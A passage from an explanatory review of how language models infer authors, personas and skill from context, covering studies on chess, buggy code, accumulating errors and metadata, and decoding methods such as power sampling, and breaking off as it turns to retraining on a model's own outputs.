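Their experiments with small networks agreed with the first limit. No prompt of six flips was optimal even for the single coin. A soft prompt, made of tuned numerical vectors instead of real tokens, did reach the optimum for the single coin, although the theory does not cover soft prompts. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped but did not reach the optimum even with 25 vectors, while retraining all the network's weights did.

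What counts as new is less clear for a large language model. A model that has learned to combine skills might do a task that no author in its training data did, and the coin experiments can't show how far this ability extends.

### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

The results so far mostly concern ideal predictors. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real models have a property that exact updating requires. For example, a model given data on 50 patients from a drug trial can predict the next patient directly, or it can first generate more patients and add them to its context. The added patients may change its prediction in any one run, but the changes should average out to zero across runs, because generated patients contain no new information.

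Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some of the simple synthetic tests. They satisfied it over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones. This drift goes beyond the self-delusion in the box game, where the model's belief about the prize doesn't move on average because the model is equally likely to open either box.

The Bayesian formula can still be a useful approximation. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models on synthetic data from five equally common sources. They fitted a Bayesian curve to how the models' predictions improved with more examples, and the fitted prior weights were noisy but roughly equal, like the true proportions. When they fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve and extrapolated, the Bayesian one had the lowest error. On the complete curves, all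 four fitted about equally well, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did something similar with personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in keeping with a persona that it would normally avoid, such as a narcissist. They then modelled the log-odds that the next answer would fit the persona as

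log-odds = b + c · N^(1−s)

where b reflects the prior, N is the number of examples, and s measures how much the value of further examples declines. Independent examples should contribute equally, which would make s zero, but the data required a positive s. If s were 1/2, for instance, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples.

The formula implies that behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly as the odds pass one to one, and then levels off. An extended version also covered direct changes to the model's internal activations, which acted like changes to the prior. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. But the formula has adjustable parameters and describes average answers to simple questions with two possible responses. Bigelow and colleagues tested only models of about this size in detail, and leave more capable ones to future work.

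### Short personas and the stories around them

Users often assign a model a persona by listing a few traits. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that such a list fits many people. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, of which sex supplies about one and a ten-year age band about three. A base model that expresses different opinions in two runs from the same short description has not made an error, because each run can draw a different person who fits. The model can keep to one person only if the context retains each new trait as it appears. A long life story or a sample of someone's own conversation narrows the choice much further than a short list of traits.

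Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. A model that has learned how people reply should predict real replies about as well as its own. The base models came close to this, which supports treating them as mixtures, though a model could match the overall spread of human replies without representing separate, coherent people. The instruction-tuned models predicted their own replies very well and people's replies much less well, even when told to simulate the user. Kang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model is no longer a simple mixture, since its personality depends little on the context.

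Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested personas on post-trained models acting as agents. They wrote three investigation games that differed only in their story. The agent looked for the source of a disease on an island, a fault in a company's computers, or a jewel thief in a mansion. Each game had the same stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Three models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, played 1,890 sessions with ten personas.

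The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the mansion. Wang and colleagues attribute these habits to the training text, where medical stories involve consultations and crime stories involve forensic work. In two of the three games, the favoured action was associated with less success for two of the three models so, as with the lottery tickets, what people usually do was a poor guide to what would work.

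A mixture made up only of authors is incomplete, because the weights need to cover kinds of document as well as kinds of people. The story gives the model little evidence about who is acting, but a lot about what usually happens next in such a text. A trait list of about 80 words is only one of the things in the prompt that affect the weights.

Within a single story, the choice of persona could make the difference between always failing and always succeeding. But a classifier trained to recognise the personas in one game was right only 10.4% of the time in another, where guessing would give 10%. The personas that carried over best described concrete actions. "Prefers learning through conversation" makes talking more likely in any story, whereas "high-level thinking" is compatible with almost any action. When the researchers replaced the action words in one such concrete persona with abstract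 words of similar meaning, its consistency across the games fell by 95%.

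## Skill inferred from context: chess games, buggy code and long tasks

If a prompt makes a predictor give more weight to some authors, signs of incompetence in the context should make it perform below its ability. Researchers have tested this with chess games, computer programs and long sums, and performance fell in each case.

A fall in performance has at least three possible explanations, which only a suitable control can distinguish. The model may infer that the author is weak and continue as that author would. It may copy a pattern in the context without inferring anything about an author. Or the context may be so unlike the training data that the model's predictions become unreliable.

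These experiments measure success or accuracy, which can fall because a model misjudges its later moves or because it makes worse ones, so none of them measures incoherence directly.

### Chess after random opening moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They started with no knowledge of the rules, yet more than 99% of their moves were legal.

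Knowing how strong the players are helps to predict their moves, so Karvonen looked for an estimate of skill inside the networks using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. On the larger model, which has 50 million parameters, a probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so more than half of the improvement over guessing came from what the model had learned.

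A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen tested whether the estimate affects play. He took the average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this "skill vector" to the model's activations should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The models then played the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. The table shows their win rates, with draws counting as half a win.

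| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves cut the larger model's win rate from about 70% to 17%. Human games rarely lead to such positions, but unfamiliar input does not seem to explain the whole drop, because adding the skill vector recovered half of it in equally unfamiliar positions. The vector added less than three points in normal games, so it did not simply make the model stronger everywhere. Karvonen suggests that there was little to gain there because the average player in the training data, rated 1,690, was already better than the model.

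These results support the view that the model infers the player's skill. A probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, although it had only two labels to choose from and was trained on ordinary games. Copying the random moves is a poor explanation, because a player who kept moving at random would almost never beat Stockfish. The half of the loss that the vector did not recover could still come from unfamiliar or more difficult positions. A further control, adding a random vector of the same size, would show how much of the recovery depends on skill in particular.

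### Playing better than everyone in the records

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a model can sometimes outplay all the people it learned from. They trained transformers on Lichess games in which no player was rated above a chosen limit, then rated the models by having them play Stockfish. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

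The two models reached these ratings when they almost always took the most probable move, instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probabilities. An example shows why this matters. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and guess among four moves in the rest. Each player finds the best move half the time:

1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/2

In any position, one player knows the best move and two are guessing, so a predictor trained on all three gives that move a probability of

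(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/2

and gives each of the other moves 1/6. Drawing moves from these probabilities is therefore no better than copying one player, but always taking the most probable move finds the best one every time.

Zhang and colleagues proved in general that if every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position, sampling moves from a perfect predictor cannot beat the best player. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that the players don't share. This only works if the mistakes vary, and they found less variety in the moves of the group with the 1500 rating limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in this way.

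The model can improve in this way without inferring that the player is strong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other routes, skill selection and skill generalisation. Inference could also help if the context showed which player to trust. In the example, if players mostly reached positions they understood, the position would be evidence about who was playing, and the predictor would give more weight to the player who knew the best move.

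The chess results therefore don't conflict. A model can play worse when the context suggests weak players, but it can also play better than any player in the data, depending on how a program chooses among its predicted moves.

### Worse code after buggy examples

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early experiment with Codex, a large language model that OpenAI made by training GPT further on public Python code. Codex had to solve 158 short programming problems, and automatic tests checked its solutions. Before each problem, the prompt contained three examples with correct solutions, three with subtly wrong solutions, or no examples. The wrong solutions had common bugs, such as counting one step too many or mistyping a single character.

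Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but performance improved more with size after correct examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex also did worse than after correct examples, so its default performance was below its best.

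The examples solved different problems from the one Codex was given, so it could not simply copy their bugs into its answer. The researchers considered whether the buggy prompts were too unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex's training data contained plenty of poor code. The gap also grows with model size, which fits the idea that the model infers how careful the author is. A subtle bug is evidence of carelessness only to a model that can detect it, and larger models should be better at this. If unfamiliar input were the problem, one might expect larger models to cope better.

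These arguments are suggestive, but a control using correct examples written in an equally unusual way would be more convincing, because it would show how much of the gap was due to unfamiliarity. A more abstract kind of copying, in which the model learns that the code in this file doesn't match its description, would be harder to rule out. In practice, this might be almost the same as inferring that the author is careless.

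Some later experiments found much larger effects but are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), a model had to finish a partly written function. CodeGen-2B's solutions passed 54.9% of the tests when the given part was correct and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They passed 9.3% when the model was given no partial code, so it would have done better to ignore the faulty beginning and start again. But a model that inferred nothing about the code's author could show a similar gap, because a correct beginning solves part of the problem, while a faulty one has to be repaired or worked around.

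Memorisation is another possible explanation when researchers test models on published code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) notes that public revision histories contain both buggy and corrected versions of the same code, so a model may have memorised the buggy one. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), four models adapting existing code to a new setting often overlooked bugs caused by the change and repeated them in their output. This looks more like copying than a judgement about the author.

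*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the Codex experiment and tests six much newer models, including GPT-5.4. It has 145 tasks built from real security flaws in 51 software projects. In each task, the researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked a model to write it again, without mentioning security. They then ran ordinary tests to see whether the new code worked and a real attack to see whether it was safe.

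Adding one piece of insecure code to the context raised by 6.3 percentage points the share of programs that passed ordinary tests but were open to attack, even when the context also contained code with the proper safeguard. These programs still worked, so the insecure example had not simply confused the models. Security-themed code from an unrelated project had almost no effect, which suggests that the models responded to the relevant details and not just to the topic.

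The insecure example handled the same kind of input as the missing code and had the same weakness, so the simplest explanation is that the models copied the example. They might also have inferred that the project's programmers don't check such inputs. Testing the models with an example that has an unrelated weakness would help distinguish these explanations, much as the Codex experiment did by using solutions to other problems.

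Models can also copy good code from the context. In one task, a program that reads GIF images could crash if an image had a width of zero. GPT-5.4 wrote vulnerable code in every run with each of four contexts that lacked a check for this. When the context instead contained a reader for another image format that had the check, the model reproduced the check every time. Across the tasks, withholding such safeguards lowered the share of secure programs by up to 8.1 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also found that coding agents, which search the project themselves, saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs. A user who knows where the safeguard is can therefore help by putting it in the prompt, whether or not the model infers anything about who wrote it.

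### Errors that lead to more errors

In the Codex experiment the researchers supplied the bugs, but during a long task a model's own mistakes accumulate in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these mistakes make further ones more likely. Each model was given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

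All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

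To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 largely avoided the effect of length, with almost perfect accuracy after 100 turns when the history was error-free, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

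An ideal predictor of mixed authors would behave similarly. Suppose 90% of authors are careful and make an error in 1% of steps, while the other 10% are careless and make one in 30% of steps. After ten steps, the predictor's estimates would be:

| Errors in the first ten steps | Probability that the author is careless | Probability of an error in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 4.7% |
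| 2 | 86% | 26% |

A model that makes this inference about text it is writing itself repeats the mistake from the box game. Here the hidden fact is the author's reliability, so a careful model could become careless after making two errors by chance.

The error-free history separates the effect of errors from the effect of length, but it doesn't show that the models inferred anything about an author. The models could not simply repeat an earlier wrong answer, because the correct total kept changing. But they might have treated the wrong answers as worked examples of how to do the task, and Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning. Artificial histories full of errors may also be unfamiliar to the models. A useful control would attribute the same wrong totals to someone else, much as Tsui moved identical errors between the user's message and the model's reply.

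Reasoning before answering made a large difference. Qwen3 models trained to "think" first were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because their previous reasoning was no longer in the context. Their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

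Limiting the context to the most recent turns also helped models that did not reason in this way. They had fewer of their own errors to follow and stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because each step needs only the latest total, but many tasks need information from much earlier. Telling models to check their earlier work was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which often made mistakes in the checks. For a user, removing errors from the context may therefore work better than asking a model to watch for them.

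We know less about how often this happens in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and looked for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). These are rough judgements, made without an error-free version of each run for comparison. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

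### Telling the model where a text comes from

A prompt can also name a source without including examples of its work. The Codex researchers suggested labelling training data by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a related idea by putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during training. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model could also work without them.

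Afterwards, the researchers put a web address in front of the questions in ten standard tests. They made up one suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and didn't try alternatives. The addresses raised the average score of a model with 1.6 billion parameters from 56.7 to 57.2. An ordinary model of the same size scored 55.7 without them and 55.8 with them. The gains are small, and with 1,000 questions per test they could be due to chance.

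Comparing two real websites gave a clearer result. The researchers used no worked examples here, so the address was the only thing that changed.

| Address before the question | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Common-sense questions | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

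The first site is a message board known for offensive content and the second is a trivia site. Results with the two addresses differed by 7.3 percentage points on the common-sense questions. Both prompts include an address, so the presence of one can't explain the difference, and neither address contains an answer or an example the model could copy. The model must have learned something about what usually follows each kind of address.

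A trivia site contains many short questions with correct answers, so the model may have learned to treat its address as a sign of the right kind of document rather than of skill. A fairer test would compare two quiz sites with the same format, one reliable and one full of mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with random strings, one for each site. Training with these strings improved the model's general performance as much as training with real addresses did. The training benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, and the addresses did not need to be meaningful. Prompting with an invented address, however, can help only if the model has learned what the words in an address suggest.

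Training with labels can also make a model worse at identifying a source when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, it scored 50.3 on average, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied the problem using artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers knew. Labels helped a model learn what each source produces but made it harder for the model to infer the source from the text alone. When a prompt is too short to reveal the source, such a model can do worse than one trained without labels.

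## Changing how the next token is drawn instead of the prompt

Chess models outplayed the people in their training data only when they took the most probable move instead of sampling. Other changes to how tokens are chosen can also make a language model do better with the same prompt and weights. Where they work, the model could already have produced a better answer, so the prompt was not the only obstacle.

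### Subtracting the habit of reciting the alphabet

In 2023, language models had trouble writing the alphabet with one letter missing. When asked to skip the ninth letter, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time. In *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, Douglas suspected that the model's strong prior for the ordinary alphabet overwhelmed the instruction, and tried the same remedy on GPT-2 as in the lottery example, dividing by the prior.

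At the point where a letter should be missing, the program gets the model's scores for every possible next token twice, once with the instruction and once with only the letters so far. It then subtracts the second set from the first. The scores are log-probabilities plus a constant, so subtracting them amounts to computing

p(token | instruction, letters) / p(token | letters)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to p(instruction | letters, token). It measures how strongly the token suggests that someone wrote the text in response to the instruction.

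An example with invented figures shows how this can help or go wrong. Suppose the instruction is to skip the fourth letter, and the text so far is "A-B-C-".

| Next token | With the instruction | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
| E | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| Tenth | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |

The ratio correctly ranks E above D, but it ranks an irrelevant word above both. In the real experiment, too, the tokens that gained most after "A-B-C-" included "Repeat", "Tenth" and "Tune". Douglas's program therefore chose the token with the highest ratio from the five that were most likely without the instruction. The number five was arbitrary, and Douglas expected the best cutoff to vary between tasks. This method also excludes any answer that only the instruction makes plausible.

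GPT-2 got 8 of the 24 letters right with this rule and none without it. Adding worked examples to the prompt had produced only one or two correct answers, which the model copied from the examples. Picking at random from five tokens that always included the right letter would give about 5 correct answers, so 8 is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the ratio favoured the right letter over the usual next one in 18 of 24 cases, and in 21 when the instruction no longer mentioned the alphabet.

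Douglas tested only the places where a letter should be missing. If the word "skipping" made every jump more likely, the rule would also skip letters that belong in the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction shifted GPT-2's probabilities in a useful direction, but not that the rule could write the whole sequence correctly.

Two better-known methods also work by subtraction. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's log-probabilities from a stronger model's, and considers only tokens that the stronger model finds reasonably likely. Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, compares one model with and without the prompt, as Douglas did, but lets the user choose how much the difference counts:

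score = log p(token | letters) + γ · log( p(token | instruction, letters) / p(token | letters) )

Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the prompt. With the figures in the table, D scores highest when γ is 2, E when it is 3, and "Tenth" when it is 4. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) describes a third method, DoLa, as comparing a late layer of the network with an earlier one to reduce hallucination.

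### Sharpening each step or the whole text

Dividing by the prior changed nothing in the three-card game, where the difficulty lay in the later moves. Power sampling, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced for language models, does take later tokens into account. It makes likely texts more likely, which researchers call sharpening.

The usual way to sharpen a model's output is to lower its temperature. At each step, the program raises every next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. The temperature is 1/α. Power sampling instead applies the exponent to the probability of the whole text:

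π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts x′.

Sharpening can help because a model may assign the right answer a higher probability than any single wrong one and still usually give a wrong one, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search*. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each, sharpening with an exponent of 4 raises the right answer's probability to 92%.

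Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use a small example to show why it matters whether the exponent applies to steps or to whole texts. A model has to answer "what is 2 + 2?" It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. After planning it calculates, and then answers 4 with probability 0.95 and 5 otherwise. After guessing, it answers 4 with probability 0.55 and 5 otherwise. The four possible texts have these probabilities:

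| Text | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature (α = 4) | Power distribution (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, answer 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, answer 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, answer 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Total for the right answer | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Guessing is the more likely first step, so a low temperature makes it even more likely. But the probability of guessing is split between two answers, while planning nearly always leads to 4. The most likely complete text is therefore a plan followed by the answer 4.

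Ji and colleagues prove that the power distribution gives each next token a weight of

p(token)^α · Σ p(continuation | token)^α

Low-temperature sampling uses the first factor. The second is larger when the model is more certain how the text will continue. In the example it is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing, enough to reverse their order. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the difference between the two methods depends entirely on how spread out the continuations are. No rule that uses only next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution in general.

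### Rewriting a draft

There are far too many texts to compute the sum in the formula. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. The program writes a draft in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block at a low temperature, it does the following ten times:

1. Pick a random position in the draft so far.
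2. Rewrite everything from that position to the end of the block.
3. Replace the old draft x with the new draft x′ with probability

min( 1, p(x′)^α · q(x | x′) / ( p(x)^α · q(x′ | x) ) )

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of producing the new draft by rewriting the old one. It corrects for some drafts being easier to produce than others. With enough rewrites, the drafts would follow the power distribution exactly.

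The method needs no training and no way of checking answers, but it is slow, generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling in Karan and Du's tests. They used an exponent of 4 and tested the method on MATH500 (competition maths), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They compared the results with those from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, applied to maths problems with known answers.

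| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
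| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Changing only how tokens are drawn raised the two Qwen models' scores on MATH500 by more than 20 points. Low temperature alone accounted for most of this. Power sampling came close to GRPO on maths and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models were not trained on. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO made that model worse at programming. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is about three more correct answers.

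### Faster samplers and simpler rivals

Several papers in 2026 made the method faster. Instead of rewriting text repeatedly, Ji and colleagues estimate the second factor in the token weight by generating eight continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for the original method, and scored similarly or better. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends several candidate texts in parallel, dropping some and duplicating others as it goes, and runs up to 17.6 times as fast as the original method.

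Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, kept the rewriting but changed where it starts. A random position usually falls after the important choices, such as which proof strategy to use, so most rewrites change only details. Their program starts more often at positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. In a test on MATH500, rewriting from such positions produced more varied final answers than rewriting from positions where uncertainty had hardly risen. On Qwen2.5-7B, the change raised the MATH500 score from 67.4% to 71.9% and the GPQA score from 29.4%, which ordinary sampling also scored, to 30.2%. These scores are averages over eight runs.

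Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these programs sample from the power distribution. When they ran the method from *Power-SMC* with 64 candidates, the final candidates had only six distinct beginnings, and changing the exponent had little effect on how likely the resulting texts were. They conclude that the samplers mostly search for likely text. A simpler search, which regularly keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial texts and copies them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC*'s method and 63.1% for low temperature.

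Other comparisons with simple methods are mixed. Zhou and colleagues gave their sampler and a best-of-N search about the same number of tokens, and their sampler scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each MATH500 problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This method scored 78.9%, which is better than either version of power sampling and about the same as GRPO.

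All these methods repeat their extra work for every question. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate its own sharpened output. On MATH500, the trained model generated a single answer per question and achieved 94% of the improvement that a 16-candidate sampler gave the untrained model.

Power sampling improves a model less after reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, Ji and colleagues' sampler raised the MATH500 score only from 49.2% to 50.2%, while low-temperature sampling reduced it to 41.2%. This fits the view that reinforcement learning had already done much of the sharpening.

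### Power sampling as repeated goal conditioning

Sharpening whole texts can also reduce the harm from incoherence, which is choosing as if one's own later moves will be poor. Neither Karan and Du nor Karwowski and Douglas apply power sampling to the three-card game, but the effect is easy to work out. The goal-conditioned agent plays three diamonds with probability 1/3 and each of the four sequences starting with a heart with probability 1/6. Sharpening its play with an exponent of 4 gives:

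| Way of drawing the cards | Plays three diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conditioning | 33% | 67% |
| The same at low temperature | 6% | 53% |
| The same with power sampling | 80% | 90% |

Low temperature makes the cautious first card almost certain. Power sampling compares complete games, and three diamonds is the most likely one.

A more general link is also missing from both papers, but follows from their definitions. Suppose the goal is to write text that the base model finds likely. Karwowski and Douglas treat a reward as the logarithm of a probability of success, so a reward of log p(x) means that a text x succeeds with probability p(x). Conditioning on success multiplies each text's probability by p(x), which gives p(x)² after rescaling. Conditioning the new model on the same goal multiplies it by p(x) again. After k rounds,

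π_k(x) ∝ p(x) · p(x)^k = p(x)^(k+1)

This is the power distribution with exponent k + 1. Appending a chosen token to the text is deterministic, so conditioning token by token gives the same result. This agrees with Karwowski and Douglas's theorem that, in deterministic settings, repeated goal conditioning is equivalent to lowering a temperature.

The closest published result is by Tomihari and Sato, who consider reinforcement learning with log p(x) as the reward and a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy is then the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β, which is again k + 1 when β = 1/k.

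An exponent of 4 therefore corresponds to three rounds of goal conditioning. In the plan-or-guess example, the probability of planning rises from 40% to 44%, then 50%, then 55%. In each round, the model evaluates the first step by how the previous round's model would continue. With each round, that previous model is more likely to continue with likely text, so the evaluation becomes more realistic. As the number of rounds grows, the incoherence disappears and the model writes only the most likely text, whether or not it is correct.

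### When the most likely text is wrong

A small change to the plan-or-guess example makes sharpening harmful. Suppose that after guessing, the model gives the wrong answer, 5, 90% of the time. The most likely text is now a guess followed by 5, with a probability of 54%. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 44% of the time, while power sampling with an exponent of 4 gives it only 20%.

Tomihari and Sato show that the benefit of sharpening depends on the covariance between a text's correctness and its log-probability, measured under the power distribution. For a small increase in the exponent,

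rate of change in the success rate = Cov( correctness, log p(x) )

If correct texts tend to be more likely than incorrect ones, the success rate rises, and otherwise it falls.

Power sampling would therefore make some of the earlier failures worse. In the lottery example, an exponent of 4 would raise the probability of buying tickets from 90% to 99.98%. With the invented alphabet figures, applying the same exponent to the next letter would raise the odds of D over E from 20 to 1 to 160,000 to 1. Dividing by the prior does the opposite. It favours whatever the goal or instruction makes more likely than usual, so it helps when a common habit is more likely than a better answer. Power sampling helps when the best answer is already the most likely one but has many rivals.

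Even when sharpening makes correct texts more likely overall, it can lead a vote among several answers to the wrong result. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, describe a case where several moderately likely lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, but the most likely one leads to a wrong answer. Suppose three correct lines have a probability of 15% each and the wrong one has 30%. Without sharpening, the right answer wins the vote by 45% to 30%. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 makes the wrong line more than five times as likely as the three correct ones together.

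To test this, the researchers generated eight answers to each question and compared a plain vote with one that weighted answers as the power distribution would. The weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The weights depend on the probabilities of whole texts, which can differ enormously, so the weighted vote may often have just selected the most likely of the eight answers.

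Length is another problem, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. A 10-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 is about 37 times as likely as a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9. Raising both answers' probabilities to the power of 4 makes the short one about 1.8 million times as likely. When Talwar and colleagues trained a base model to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became far too short. The samplers had avoided this because they never got close enough to the distribution. An instruction-tuned version of the same model kept its answers to a reasonable length and scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at a low temperature.

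Because likelihood is an imperfect guide, Meng and colleagues add a second signal from inside the network. They found that uncertainty in the intermediate layers tends to last longer when a model is writing a correct answer. The signal is weak and ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 60% of the time. But using it to choose between drafts of similar likelihood improved on ordinary power sampling in all twelve combinations of model and test, typically by about four points.

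## Retraining on own outputs, and whether prompting then matters less

Prompts and sampling methods leave a model's weights unchanged, but developers can also train a model on its own actions and their results. Douglas and colleagues argue that this training remedies both incoherence and self-delusion, and that it may be one reason why post-training makes base models more capable. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers. If they are right, post-trained models should depend less on careful prompting.

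### The card game, round after round

After one round of goal conditioning, the agent in the three-card game starts with a diamond one time in three, because random players who started that way seldom completed the row. Suppose this agent plays many games, a new predictor learns from them, and we condition the new predictor on winning. In the new games, every player who starts with a diamond wins, while a first heart still wins half the time:

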